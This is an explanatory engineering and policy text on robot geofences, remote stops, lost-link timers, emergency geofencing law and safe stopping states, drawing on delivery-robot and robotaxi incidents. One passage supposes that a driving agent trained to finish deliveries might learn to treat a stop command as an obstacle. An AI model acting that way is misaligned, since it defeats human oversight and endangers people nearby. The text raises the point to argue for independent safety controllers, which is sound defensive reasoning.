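Moving from outdoors to indoors is risky because the robot can lose its satellite signal. If the software keeps using the last satellite position, the calculated distance to the boundary stays the same while the robot moves. At 1.7 metres a second, a position that is ten seconds old may be wrong by 17 metres. The software should add that distance to the position error and stop the robot when the total exceeds the room left before the boundary.

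### Jamming and false signals

Such weak signals are easy to disturb. Jamming drowns them out with radio noise, leaving the receiver without a position, but the software can detect this and stop the robot. False signals that imitate the satellites are a more serious problem for a geofence, because the receiver calculates a wrong position and may report it as accurate. The geofence may then stop a robot that is still on its site, or let one leave while the owner's app shows it at home.

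The best-documented cases of interference with satellite positioning involve aircraft and ships. Mowers and delivery robots use the same satellites, so they are presumably exposed too, though for most owners theft is a more likely threat. Interference affects every receiver in range, so it matters more to a company with fifty robots in one district than to the owner of one mower.

### Comparing independent sensors

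The usual defence is to estimate the position in several ways and compare the results. Without using satellites, a robot can count the turns of its wheels, measure its acceleration and rotation, and match its camera images against stored views of the street.

For example, suppose a robot's wheel-based position estimate drifts by up to 2% of the distance travelled, and its satellite estimate is accurate to within three metres. After 100 metres the two should agree to within five metres, so if they are 15 metres apart, at least one is wrong. After a kilometre the wheel-based estimate alone may be off by 20 metres, and a 15-metre gap no longer indicates a fault. The robot therefore has to reset the wheel-based estimate regularly from something reliable, such as a street corner that its cameras recognise.

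When two position estimates disagree, the software cannot tell from them alone which is wrong. A third estimate can break the tie, but near a boundary it is safer to calculate the signed distance to the boundary from each estimate (positive inside the site) and act on the smallest. If satellite positioning places the robot six metres inside and the cameras place it one metre inside, the robot moves as though it had one metre left. It will therefore stop needlessly whenever any one sensor wrongly places it too close to the boundary or outside it.

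Comparing sensors catches errors only if they fail for different reasons. A collision in Chicago in March 2026 illustrates the difficulty, although it involved obstacle detection, not positioning. GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026) reports that on 22 March a Serve Robotics robot drove through the glass of a bus shelter. Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, said that its robots carry three internal sensors as well as cameras, so that when one fails the others usually catch the failure, but this time all three failed at once.

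The glass is the most likely cause. It was hard to see in video from the robot, and Vijay Kumar, dean of engineering at the University of Pennsylvania, suspected that the light or the reflections had changed. He said that dirt and snow make glass easier to detect in winter, and that a rainstorm can make it transparent again.

Sensors fail together much more often when their failures share a cause. Suppose each of three sensors misses one glass pane in a hundred. If the misses are independent, all three miss the same pane once in a million. But if one pane in a thousand is so clean that none of the sensors can detect it, all three miss about one pane in a thousand, however well they detect ordinary glass. A manufacturer that multiplied the separate failure rates would underestimate the combined rate by a factor of about a thousand.

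Two days after the Serve crash, a Coco Robotics robot hit another shelter, this time after a remote operator chose to steer it around one of the shelter's posts and through the shelter itself. Coco blamed the operator's judgement and dull light, which made the glass hard for the sensors to detect. An operator who sees the street through the robot's cameras cannot reliably catch what those cameras miss.

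Adding a different kind of sensor helps more than adding another of the same kind. Malakhi Hopkins, a doctoral student in Kumar's laboratory, is working on an ultrasonic sensor that detects clear glass because sound does not pass through it. Two satellite receivers do not provide two independent checks on a robot's position, since both would pick up much the same reflections and the same false signals.

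Serve responded by slowing its robots near bus shelters. If the robots take the shelters' locations from a map, this is a soft geofence, and it will miss any shelter built since the map was last updated.

### When the stored boundary is out of date

Comparing position sensors cannot reveal a misplaced boundary, because every sensor may be giving the robot's correct position. Some mowers store their maps relative to the fixed receiver that sends corrections. If someone moves that receiver half a metre, the whole keep-in fence shifts by the same distance and may then include part of a flower bed or pond. The mower will still follow the misplaced fence to within centimetres.

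A street can change within minutes, unlike a garden, which changes a few times a year. On 15 June 2026 police in Chandler, Arizona, were responding to a possible weapons-related incident when Dot, a delivery robot owned by the American company DoorDash, came down the street. Dot travels on roads, cycle lanes and pavements. It weighs 350 pounds and can reach 20 mph, according to Fortune (2025).

Prada's *A DoorDash Delivery Robot Wandered Into an Active SWAT Scene* (2026) retells a local television report. Video showed the robot trying to roll through the secured area while officers repeatedly ordered it to turn around. According to KYMA's *DoorDash delivery robot disrupts SWAT operation* (2026), the robot did not leave even when the tactical team set off flash-bang explosives at the window of a home. Police eventually contacted DoorDash, and a technician took the robot away in a truck. *Food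 Delivery Robot Caught in the Middle of Arizona SWAT Situation*, a summary an editorial team produced with AI tools, mentions no injuries involving the robot.

ClickOnDetroit's *DoorDash robot rolls up on SWAT standoff* (2026) reports that the robot disregarded commands to leave. Moritz's *DoorDash Food Delivery Robot Refuses to Leave SWAT Scene* quotes DoorDash's statement, taken from The Independent, that the robot "behaved as designed — stopping and waiting safely while authorities managed the scene". Both accounts can be true if the robot first drove towards the officers and then stopped. But DoorDash's statement does not explain why the robot entered the scene.

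Dot was probably inside its service area. DoorDash launched it in Tempe and Mesa, which both border Chandler, and later said the service was expanding in the greater Phoenix area. The robot was also making a scheduled delivery nearby, so the company's software had evidently accepted an address there. This evidence does not confirm that the street was on DoorDash's map. Even if it was, the robot was on an excursion, because the police had closed the street and so removed it from the robot's authorised area. The map did not include the closure, and none of the accounts mentions anyone telling DoorDash about it before the robot arrived.

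Recovering the robot in Chandler took a person and a truck, and it is also unclear whether anyone could have driven it out remotely. Fortune wrote at Dot's launch in October 2025 that the robot had no remote operating capabilities and that field staff would have to go to one in trouble. Moritz writes that operators can respond to problems remotely, with local staff handling anything that needs hands. DoorDash may have added remote control between the two accounts, or "respond" may mean something less than driving.

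### When the line misses the point

A delivery robot crossed a police scene in Los Angeles in 2022 for a different reason. It reached yellow tape near Hollywood High School, where officers were responding to a reported shooting that turned out to be a hoax. A television cameraman lifted the tape, and the robot crossed the junction past the officers (American Police Beat, *Food delivery robot drives through LAPD active crime scene in viral video*, 2022).

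This boundary was up to date and in the right place, but the robot seems to have treated the tape as an ordinary obstacle and the street as clear once the tape was out of the way. A pedestrian would have understood that the tape meant "keep out" and that a cameraman had no authority to let anyone past it.

The Coco crash is partly an example of this too. The floor of a bus shelter is part of the pavement, so a keep-in fence around the pavement would include it. The company afterwards told its operators that robots should never go through bus shelters, however clear the way looks. Presumably everyone at Coco would already have agreed with that rule, but no one stated it until after the crash.

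The Chandler incident raises the harder question of what a robot should do when a keep-out zone appears around it. "You may not be here" could reasonably mean either "stop" or "leave". DoorDash designed its robot to stop, but the officers in Chandler wanted it to leave. There is a case for stopping, since a robot that drives off through a police operation may cross in front of armed officers.

The barrier rule described earlier cannot guide a robot out of a new keep-out zone that already surrounds it. With *γ* = 0.4, each step must leave the robot with at least 60% of its previous signed distance, which is negative inside the zone. A robot 50 metres inside would therefore have to be no more than 30 metres inside after one step of a fraction of a second, which no delivery robot can do. A controller that brakes when it finds no solution would hold the robot inside the zone. The designer has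 to write a separate rule for getting out, with a route and a speed, and decide when waiting is safer.

### California's emergency geofencing rule

California now has a procedure for telling driverless vehicles about a closure. It took effect on 1 July 2026, about two weeks after the Chandler incident, and would not have applied in Arizona anyway. Under section 38751 of the state's Vehicle Code (published by FindLaw), an emergency response official, such as a police officer, firefighter or dispatcher, may send a manufacturer an "emergency geofencing message" naming a place that its vehicles must leave or avoid. The message must state how long the restriction will last, and the official may extend it.

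The manufacturer must "issue direction to its fleet to leave or avoid the area identified" within two minutes of receiving the message. That deadline applies to sending the instruction. The matching clause in the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) regulations, *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, uses nearly the same words, and neither text sets a time by which the vehicles must be gone.

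Some reports give a different impression. Used Car News' *State DMV Adopts Autonomous Vehicle Regs* says that vehicles must "immediately exit" the area. Inside Global Tech, a legal publication, writes that a manufacturer must direct its fleet "to leave and avoid the area within two minutes", which could mean that the limit applies to the instruction or to the vehicles' departure. The confusion may come from the California DMV's own announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). It says that any vehicle inside the zone must exit and that no others may enter, but applies the two-minute limit to the manufacturer's instruction.

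The drafting history supports the narrower reading. In its April 2025 draft, California DMV (2025) defined an avoidance area as one where driverless vehicles could not operate until the agency that issued the message let them return. Commenters objected that this went beyond the statute. According to the *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department agreed and changed the definition to one based on the manufacturer's duty to issue direction.

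A vehicle at 20 mph covers just over a kilometre in two minutes, so a company could meet the deadline while one of its cars drove through the zone. The company would still have a reason to act faster because, according to the announcement, it may face limits on its permit or a suspension if its vehicles break the restriction.

The size of the zone gets less attention. An official may identify the place by a street address, a junction, coordinates or any other customary means. Coordinates can describe a polygon, but an address is only a point, so somebody must decide how far the zone extends around it. If one company draws a circle with a radius of 100 metres and another uses 300 metres, the second zone covers nine times the area. The first company's cars could then wait just over 100 metres from a house that police have surrounded, while the second company's stayed more than 300 metres away,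 and both companies would believe they had complied. A standard radius for messages that give only an address would prevent this inconsistency.

### Pavement robots and city permits

The California rule probably does not cover pavement robots. The DMV's testing article regulates motor vehicles on public roads, and the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators' *Automated Delivery Vehicles and Devices Whitepaper* states that a personal delivery device (the legal term for a small delivery robot) is neither a motor vehicle nor a low-speed vehicle. The delivery rules the DMV was proposing in 2019 also applied to vehicles on public roads and not to pavement robots, according to a correction to Jamthe (2019), in *Delivery AVs and bots could pick up data, too*.

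The distinction between pavement robots and road vehicles is blurry, since pavement robots regularly cross roads. DoorDash's Dot is even harder to classify because it travels along the road like a small car. California's low-speed autonomous vehicle category starts above 20 mph. Dot's top speed is exactly 20 mph, so it falls outside that category, but it could still count as an ordinary autonomous vehicle. If DoorDash brought Dot to California, the department would have to decide whether it does.

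California also has something close to a legal keep-in fence for road vehicles. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a manufacturer to certify that its vehicles "are designed to be incapable of" driving themselves outside the areas and conditions it has disclosed. This is a strong promise for any system that depends on a position estimate, because a car ten metres outside its area can keep driving if the estimate places it inside.

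Cities set most of the rules on where pavement robots may go, and the rules vary. San Francisco banned the robots from most streets after a public outcry and created a permit for limited testing, Jamthe reported in 2019. In Chicago, about 100 robots from Coco and Serve operate under a pilot programme. The GRASP Lab article says that the programme will end in May 2027 unless the City Council acts, and that residents can send complaints through the city's 311 service.

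City of Boston's *Sidewalk delivery robots* sets out more detailed standards for companies that want to test there:

- robots should not go much faster than 5 mph or weigh more than 150 pounds with cargo, which would rule out Dot on both counts;
- a trial should begin with no more than 12 robots, operating between 5 a.m. and midnight;
- robots should stay off the streets during parades, road races and similar events;
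- companies should be able to lock down and remove their robots when the city's transportation department directs them to.

Software can enforce some of these standards directly. It can treat a parade route as a keep-out zone with a start and end time, provided that someone enters the route. Boston also asks for "additional caution" near schools and "limited and careful operations" around large sporting events, which a company has to translate into numbers. It might choose a speed limit of 3 mph within 50 metres of a school gate at the start and end of the school day. The city would be wise to ask what the company chose, because otherwise each company will define caution for itself.

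Boston's power to order robots off the street is broader than California's because it covers any safety concern and asks companies to remove their robots as well as instruct them. It is weaker because the published standards give no deadline and the order comes from the transportation department. A police officer who finds a robot at a cordon at 11 p.m. needs a faster process.

### Letting officials redraw the boundary

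The benefit of emergency geofencing depends on how long the emergency lasts. The Chandler operation lasted long enough for a technician to arrive with a truck. A message sent when the police closed the street would probably have diverted Dot before it got there. In the first minutes of a shooting or a gas leak, nobody has time to write to robot companies, so the robot needs to recognise tape, flashing lights and officers for itself. A robot that has lost its data connection also won't receive the order and will keep following the old map, which is an argument for maps that expire unless the company's server renews them.

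Anyone who can redraw a boundary can also redraw it wrongly. A dispatcher may type the wrong street. An impostor may invent an emergency, and an order covering a whole district could halt hundreds of robots at once. Officials may close a larger area than necessary or forget to reopen it. Because delivery robots carry cameras, ordering them off a street also removes possible recordings of what the police do there.

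California's statute limits some of this damage. A geofencing message can only tell vehicles to leave or avoid an area, so a forged one cannot open an area that was closed. Officials may send messages only in response to sudden, unexpected occurrences that demand immediate action, and every message must carry a duration based on a "reasonable assessment" of the emergency. But the statute sets no maximum size or duration, and it does not specify how manufacturers should verify that a message is genuine. It requires only that officials use "commonly available communication methods", which would seem to include an ordinary phone call or email.

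The simplest check is for the company to call the agency back. Under the statute, a manufacturer has 30 business days after an official gives notice of wanting to use the system to supply everything needed to send messages. The two sides could exchange telephone numbers during that period. When a message arrives, the company would ring the agency's dispatch centre on the recorded number and ask whether it sent the message. Any police department can do this, but the call uses up part of the two minutes and works badly when the dispatchers are overwhelmed.

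A digital signature is faster. The agency's computer combines the message with a secret key to produce a code, and the company checks that code with a matching public key. If anyone changes a coordinate, the check fails. The signed message should also include the time and a serial number, so that nobody can reuse an old order. If only dispatch centres held keys, thousands of officers would not need to carry one, and an officer at the scene could request a zone by radio.

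A valid signature shows which key signed the message, but not that the emergency is real, the address is right, or the person at the keyboard was entitled to be there. The order itself therefore needs limits, such as automatic expiry, a second official's approval for large zones, and a log that someone outside the agency reviews.

A company must also decide whether to obey a restriction message before verifying it. Let *p* be the probability that the message is genuine, *H* the harm avoided by obeying a genuine one, and *C* the harm caused by obeying a false one. Obeying is better when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*. If having a robot in the middle of a police operation is 100 times as bad as delaying a few dinner deliveries, the company should obey even when only one message in fifty is genuine. For a zone that covers half the city, *C* is far larger, particularly if some of the robots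 are carrying medicines. A sensible policy would be to obey small, short restrictions at once and verify them afterwards, but to verify large ones before obeying them.

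## Stopping and immobilising a robot from a distance

An order to keep robots out of a street works only if someone can stop the robots heading for it. A stopped robot gets no further from its site, but depending on where and how it stops, it can block a road or, if it is a humanoid, fall on someone.

### Kinds of stop

The main kinds of stop differ in what triggers them and in how the robot gets moving again.

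| Stop | Usual trigger | How the robot moves again |
|---|---|---|
| Normal stop | The end of a task, or the owner's pause button | On the next ordinary command |
| Protective stop | A sensor or boundary check that detects a hazard | Often by itself, once the hazard has gone |
| Emergency stop | A person pressing a button on or near the robot | After someone resets the button and then gives a start command |
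| Remote stop | A supervisor's command from a distance | On a normal restart command |
| Immobilisation | An owner or operator who wants the robot to stay put | Only after an authorised party releases it |
| Power cut | A switch, a fault or a flat battery | When power returns, if the software allows it |

A robot must not resume by itself after an emergency stop, because the person who pressed the button may still have a hand under the machine. It can do so after stopping for an obstacle such as a dog, once the dog has gone. Resetting the emergency stop button should allow a restart but not trigger one. A remote command that can skip the reset removes this protection. At least one robotic mower has restarted despite its emergency stop.

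Immobilisation suits a stolen robot, or one whose software the operator no longer trusts. The operator should normally stop the robot in a suitable place before immobilising it, since a robot that locks itself halfway across a road stays there until someone authorised to release it arrives. Recovery crews also need a way to release the brakes by hand, or they will have to drag a heavy machine with its wheels locked.

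Engineers also sort stops into three categories, according to what happens to the motors' power:

- Category 0 cuts the power at once, and the machine coasts or its brakes clamp.
- Category 1 keeps the power on while the motors bring the machine to a controlled halt, then cuts it.
- Category 2 brings the machine to the same controlled halt but leaves the power on, so that the motors can hold their position.

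A remote stop can be category 0, 1 or 2. Machine-safety standards allow only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop, because category 2 leaves the motors powered and able to move.

Category 0 is often the safest way to stop a spinning blade, but it does not always give the shortest stop. The example pavement robot from earlier brakes from 1.7 metres a second to a halt in 0.96 metres. If a power cut left it rolling freely and slowing at only 0.3 m/s², it would travel 4.8 metres, and on a slope it might not stop at all. Spring-loaded brakes solve this for wheeled machines because electricity holds them open, so they close whenever the power fails.

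### From the supervisor's screen to the brakes

In a well-designed robot, a remote stop goes through these steps:

1. The supervisor sees a problem, selects the robot on a screen and presses stop.
2. The company's server checks that this person may stop this robot, then sends the command over the mobile network.
3. The robot's radio receives the command, and the robot checks who sent it and passes it to the safety controller, a small separate computer on board.
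4. The safety controller orders the motors to slow down and measures whether the wheels really are slowing.
5. When the wheels have stopped, or if they take too long, the controller cuts the motor power and the brakes clamp.
6. The robot reports that it has stopped. Until this report arrives, the supervisor's screen should show the stop only as requested.

A remote stop can back up the robot's own boundary check but is too slow to replace it. Suppose the picture reaches the supervisor 0.3 seconds late, the supervisor takes 1.5 seconds to react, and the command takes another 0.3 seconds to reach the brakes. At 1.7 metres a second, the robot travels 3.6 metres before it starts to brake and 4.5 metres before it stops. If it had veered off at 10 degrees from the middle of a two-metre pavement, it would have moved 0.8 metres sideways, enough to put one side of a 0.6-metre-wide robot over the kerb.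 A supervisor who was not already looking at the right screen would take longer to react.

The safety controller should carry out the stop without relying on the AI that drives the robot. The driving software may be what has failed, and frozen software cannot act on a command. The driving software is also large, partly learned from data and frequently updated, so nobody can test how it will respond to a stop in every situation. A safety controller can run a program short enough for engineers to check thoroughly. An agent trained to finish its deliveries might also learn to treat a stop as an obstacle, which is much less dangerous if the safety controller can cut the robot's power.

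The safety controller's hardware must also be independent of the AI's computer. If the stop signal passes through that computer on its way to the motors, a computer crash will block it. The controller therefore needs its own connection to the motors and its own measurement of speed. It can cut power but cannot steer, so if it fails, the most likely result is an unnecessary stop, which is usually acceptable for a wheeled robot.

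### Why a walking robot falls

A four-wheeled robot stays upright when it loses power, but a two-legged robot keeps its balance by making constant small corrections with its motors. A category 0 stop cuts power to those motors immediately, so the two-legged robot falls.

A standing robot falls quickly when it loses power. If it is modelled as a rigid body with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the ground, and is leaning by 5 degrees when the power goes, it will be leaning by 45 degrees about 0.9 seconds later. It may fold up even sooner if its knees go limp. A 60-kilogram robot whose centre of mass drops by 0.7 metres releases about 410 joules, as much as a 10-kilogram toolbox falling from just over four metres. The robot could land on anyone close enough to press a button on its back.

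Agility Robotics, an American company, ran into this problem as it moved Digit, its two-legged industrial robot, out of the laboratory. By its third generation, Digit's only dedicated safety system was a remote emergency stop, according to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot. When communication between the controller and the robot failed, Digit fell, creating a hazard the company had not accounted for.

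Agility next moved the safety controller on board, as a dedicated industrial computer that can intervene when the main software has a bug or makes a bad decision. It also added a category 1 stop, so that Digit comes to a controlled halt before it loses power or when it loses contact, and gave on-site staff a hand-held control for intervening. Agility did not consider these measures enough to protect people nearby, and every Digit it has deployed works behind physical barriers. The company hopes that its fifth generation will work without barriers, at a safe distance from people.

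The company is describing its own product, and it gives no figures for how often Digit fell or how long a controlled stop takes. But it has little reason to falsely report a design that made its robot fall over, and the sequence makes engineering sense because a distant controller cannot keep a robot balanced through a radio failure.

A category 1 stop requires working motors, a charged battery and sound balance software, because the robot has to crouch or plant its feet before the power goes. If the balance software has failed, a controlled stop may be impossible, and the designer has to choose between letting the robot thrash about and letting it drop. A category 2 stop keeps a humanoid standing, but the robot still moves to correct its balance and could step on someone. For now, keeping people out of the area where the robot could fall is the more dependable protection, though this is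 hard to arrange in a kitchen.

### Standards for robots that can fall

The main standards for industrial machines were not written to address this problem. According to a project summary from BSI, the British standards body, the factory-robot standard leaves out the risks of mobility, and the standard for driverless trucks excludes machines that balance themselves.

A new standard, ISO 25785-1 (*Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*), is meant to fill the gap. It covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". In June 2026 it was still a committee draft, out for consultation among ISO's members. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, a member of the working group, reports that work began in July 2025 and is expected to take three years, so publication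 before mid-2028 is unlikely. The German standards body DIN lists a European version, on which work began in January 2026.

The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, and explicitly leaves out household robots. Those come under ISO 13482, whose 2014 edition is about to be replaced. The revision, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, had reached the final approval stage by June 2026 and covers personal and commercial robots outside industry and medicine.

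Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, doubts that the revision will settle much for humanoids at home. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), Lee says that it covers hazards and risk assessment but includes no binding criteria, test methods or enforcement for the hazards that arise as people and robots react to each other. Lee adds that homes contain children, visitors, pets and clutter, and that a robot safe only in a standardised room is not really a domestic robot. A stop that works on a flat warehouse floor could topple a humanoid on a staircase.

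China's plans are broader, though also at an early stage. In August 2026 its industry ministry proposed at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). 周 and 张 (2026) report in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* that in December the ministry invited comments on plans for mandatory standards that include mechanical and electrical safety. That consultation concerns whether to write the standards, so any rule on how a humanoid should stop is some way off. Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* and found that most concentrate on physical safety, including falls, while standards receive less attention and lag behind the technology.

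### What European law requires of a supervisor

Standards like these are mostly voluntary, but the European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) is binding law. Agility expects it to replace the Machinery Directive in early 2027. It has specific rules for "autonomous mobile machinery", meaning machines that carry out their essential safety functions in their travel and working area without an operator's constant involvement.

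Under section 3.2.4 of Annex III, such a machine must have a supervisory function where relevant. This function must give a remote supervisor a complete and accurate view of where the machine is and what it is doing, and alert them when a dangerous situation has arisen or is about to. The supervisor may only use the function's controls to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. The machine must not be able to operate when the function is inactive.

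The regulation defines supervision as "remote non permanent surveillance", which doesn't require anyone to watch every robot all the time, so it is compatible with one person looking after twenty robots. It is less clear whether a supervisory function is still "active" when a robot has no mobile signal. On a strict reading, every dropped connection would be a reason for the robot to stop.

Another clause requires the design to allow the supervisor's actions only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices work. Taken literally, this would block a remote stop when the robot's camera has failed, which is when a supervisor might want one. Restricting starts and movements in this way is sensible, but a stop should remain available.

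The regulation requires the onboard control system to perform the safety functions by itself, even when a supervisor has ordered the action. A supervisor who tells a robot to start should therefore not be able to switch off its detection of people. In Europe, there is thus a legal reason as well as an engineering reason to use an onboard controller.

Remote driving comes under different rules. The regulation's definition of a driver includes someone who guides a machine by remote control. That seems to cover a 1X employee who takes control of a humanoid through a headset, since they do far more than stop or start it. Remote-controlled machinery must stop "automatically and immediately" if the driver loses control, or if the machine receives a stop signal, detects a safety-related fault, or receives no validation signal within a specified time. A humanoid's manufacturer would be unwise to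 read "immediately" as an instruction to cut the power.

Section 3.6.3.3 requires the instructions for an autonomous machine to specify the characteristics of its intended travel areas, working areas and danger zones. This is close to a written definition of the authorised area, and could help settle whether a robot was on an excursion. These areas are harder to specify well outdoors. KAN's *Safety of highly automated, driverless mobile agricultural machinery* (2025), a position paper from a German workplace-safety commission, notes that the public can generally walk into the danger zones of driverless farm machines, and that the zones change when another machine drives in. Instructions in a manual do not warn passers-by, so the regulation also requires a protected enclosure, sensors that detect people, animals and obstacles, or both, depending on the risk.

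### The lost-link timer

A supervisor cannot stop a robot that is out of contact, so an onboard lost-link timer, the "validation signal" in the European rules, triggers the stop instead. The supervisor's system sends the robot a short message at regular intervals, perhaps every half-second, and each message resets the timer. If the timer runs out, the safety controller stops the robot.

The timer setting determines how far the robot can travel unsupervised. At 1.7 metres a second, a robot with a 10-second timer can travel 17 metres before it starts braking, and about one metre more before it stops. With a 60-second timer, it can travel 102 metres before braking, which could take it round a corner and across a road.

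A very short timer stops a robot soon after it loses contact, but it also causes needless stops, because mobile connections often drop out when nothing is wrong. To illustrate the trade-off with invented figures, suppose a fleet of 3,000 robots works ten hours a day, and each robot loses its connection twice an hour, for 10 seconds on average. If the lengths of the gaps follow an exponential distribution, the share that outlasts a timer of *T* seconds is e^(−*T*/10).

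| Timer | Distance before the robot stands still | Needless stops a day, whole fleet | Needless stops per robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 4.4 m | 49,000 | 16 a day |
| 10 s | 18 m | 22,000 | 7 a day |
| 30 s | 52 m | 3,000 | 1 a day |
| 60 s | 103 m | 150 | 1 every 20 days |

A company whose robots stopped 49,000 times a day for no reason would be under strong pressure to lengthen the timer or switch it off. Each stopped robot would also obstruct the pavement. Longer timers would perform worse on real networks than they do here, because some gaps come from places with no signal, such as an underpass. A robot that stops in one of these places cannot regain contact by waiting, so it needs a rule that lets it go back a short way to where it last had a signal. Otherwise it will stay there until someone fetches it.

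A graded response is a better compromise than any single setting. The robot might slow to 0.5 metres a second after 2 seconds without contact and stop after 60. It would then cover about 32 metres instead of 102, and most gaps in contact would end before it had to stop. The right setting also depends on the supervisor's role. A minute without contact is tolerable if the robot checks its own boundary reliably, but even ten seconds is long if a human is the only protection against a wrong turn.

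The timer also cannot detect when the supervisor is away. A message from the supervisor's system shows only that the connection works, because a server can keep sending messages when nobody is watching the robot.

### How often supervisors step in

Published figures on remote supervision are scarce and come mostly from the companies. *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* (Rojas, 2026) reports on Baemin's delivery robots after two years of commercial service in Seoul. The robots covered 99.2% of their distance without human intervention. Interventions per delivery fell to about an eighth of the original number, and one operator can now supervise more than 20 robots, up from two or three.

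The 99.2% figure understates the supervisor's workload because it is based on distance. A stuck robot covers no distance while it waits for help, so long interventions barely affect the figure. Judging by distance alone, one person could in principle supervise about 125 robots, but the reported number is a little over 20. Rojas's headline, in which staff steer the robots through every crossing, overstates the workload, and the numbers in the article do not support it.

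Serve Robotics announced in December 2026 that new driving software had cut supervisor interventions by a third and raised speeds by more than 50% in difficult, crowded places. Rojas gives no starting rate, so readers cannot tell how many interventions remain. The extra speed also makes a robot harder to contain. A robot that goes 50% faster travels 50% further before a lost-link timer runs out, and its braking distance more than doubles.

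One person per 20 robots works as long as the robots need help at different times. If each robot needs attention 2% of the time, independently of the others, two or more will need it at once about 6% of the time, and one of them will have to wait briefly. If a shared fault stops all 20 and each takes three minutes to sort out, the last one waits almost an hour. Staffing that is adequate on ordinary days may therefore be inadequate during an outage.

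### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Baidu, a Chinese internet company, runs a driverless taxi service called Apollo Go. On the evening of 31 March 2026, many of its cars stopped in the streets of Wuhan. Cars are much heavier and faster than pavement robots, but the outage is a rare example of a fleet stopping all at once.

Wuhan police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. that Apollo Go cars were blocking roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Their preliminary finding was a system failure, and they reported no injuries. Witnesses cited in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) said some cars stood in fast lanes or in the middle of elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing.

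The number of cars is also uncertain. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) attributes the figure of at least 100 to a traffic officer in a video, while AP attributes a count of more than 100 to the police statement. A Chinese commentary, 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), puts the number at 80 to 100.

The cause is known only from unofficial accounts. The commentary states as fact that the cars lost contact with Baidu's central computers, which triggered a built-in rule to stop where they were. Wang reports in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, also considered a communication breakdown more likely than a fault in the driving software. One passenger heard an automated message citing a "network issue". These accounts are consistent, and the simultaneous stops suggest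 a shared cause. But Baidu had still not disclosed the cause by early September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), although a city transport official had promised in April that the findings would become public.

That passenger, Lu Guanggu, was on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road, and a journey that usually takes 20 minutes took nearly two hours. The doors opened, but Lu stayed inside because of the traffic rushing past. iFeng's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reports that another passenger pressed the emergency button repeatedly, but the system hung up each time, and customer service answered only after more than 20 calls. Stopping the robotaxis removed the risk from their own driving but left them exposed to other drivers, and Wang mentions videos of other vehicles running into the backs of stopped cars.

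Apollo Go suspended its service in Wuhan the next day. In late April, The Star carried a Bloomberg report that the authorities had stopped issuing new permits for highly automated vehicles nationwide and had told local governments to review their own safety monitoring (*China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, 2026). The report relied on unnamed sources and Reuters could not immediately verify it (The Standard, *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*), but later events support it. San Vicente (2026) reported in July, in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*, that China was authorising robotaxis again. Tessier (2026) reported in *Robotaxis en Chine* that Baidu's competitor Momenta had obtained a test licence in Shenzhen after the freeze. Apollo Go returned to three outlying districts of Wuhan in August.

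China also approved its first mandatory safety standard for automated driving on 30 July, to take effect on 1 July 2027. It covers passenger and goods vehicles, including those that drive themselves without a human ready to take over. Sun Hang, one of its drafters, explained that when such a vehicle can no longer continue safely, it should move to a safe area that does not hinder traffic and stop there (唐, 2026, *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线 从这些方面读懂新国标*). The Chinese commentary adds that the version submitted in June for approval required a car to handle a failed connection without relying on remote staff.

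Drafting of the standard began in 2025, before the Wuhan outage, according to CCTV News' *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026). Six weeks before the outage, Caixin's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026) described a draft that called for cars to move out of the way of traffic if a human driver failed to take over. Engineers evidently knew that stopping in a traffic lane was a poor safe state, but around 100 cars still did so during the outage.

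### Choosing where to stop

The stops in Wuhan are good evidence that stopping is not always safe. A stop protects people from what the robot might do next, which matters a lot when its sensors or brakes are failing. If the cars in Wuhan had only lost their connection, their cameras and steering still worked, and stopping did little to protect anyone. At least Lu's car could still move, since it left the main carriageway once the emergency call system finally responded.

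*우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태* (김, 2026) relays an argument from Chinese media that stopping can be the correct response for a single car but can endanger a city's traffic when dozens of cars stop together. Similarly, in San Francisco in December 2025, robotaxis from the American company Waymo stalled in the streets when a power cut disabled traffic lights.

Pavement robots have a smaller version of the same problem. A robot moving at 1.7 metres a second takes 4.7 seconds to cross a road eight metres wide. If it makes forty such crossings in a ten-hour day, it spends about three minutes in the road, so a stop at a random moment has about a 0.5% chance of leaving it there. If a fleet of 3,000 stopped at the same instant, about 16 robots would be in the road.

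A robot's safe state should depend on what still works. A robot that has lost only its connection can finish crossing the road and stop on the far pavement, clear of the dropped kerb that wheelchair users need. If it has lost its position estimate but its cameras work, it can creep to the nearest kerb. If it can no longer detect people, it should stop where it is and make itself conspicuous. Parts of a machine can also stop at different times. A mower should stop its blades at once even if it keeps driving until it is off the path, and a humanoid carrying a pan of hot water should put the pan down before it kneels.

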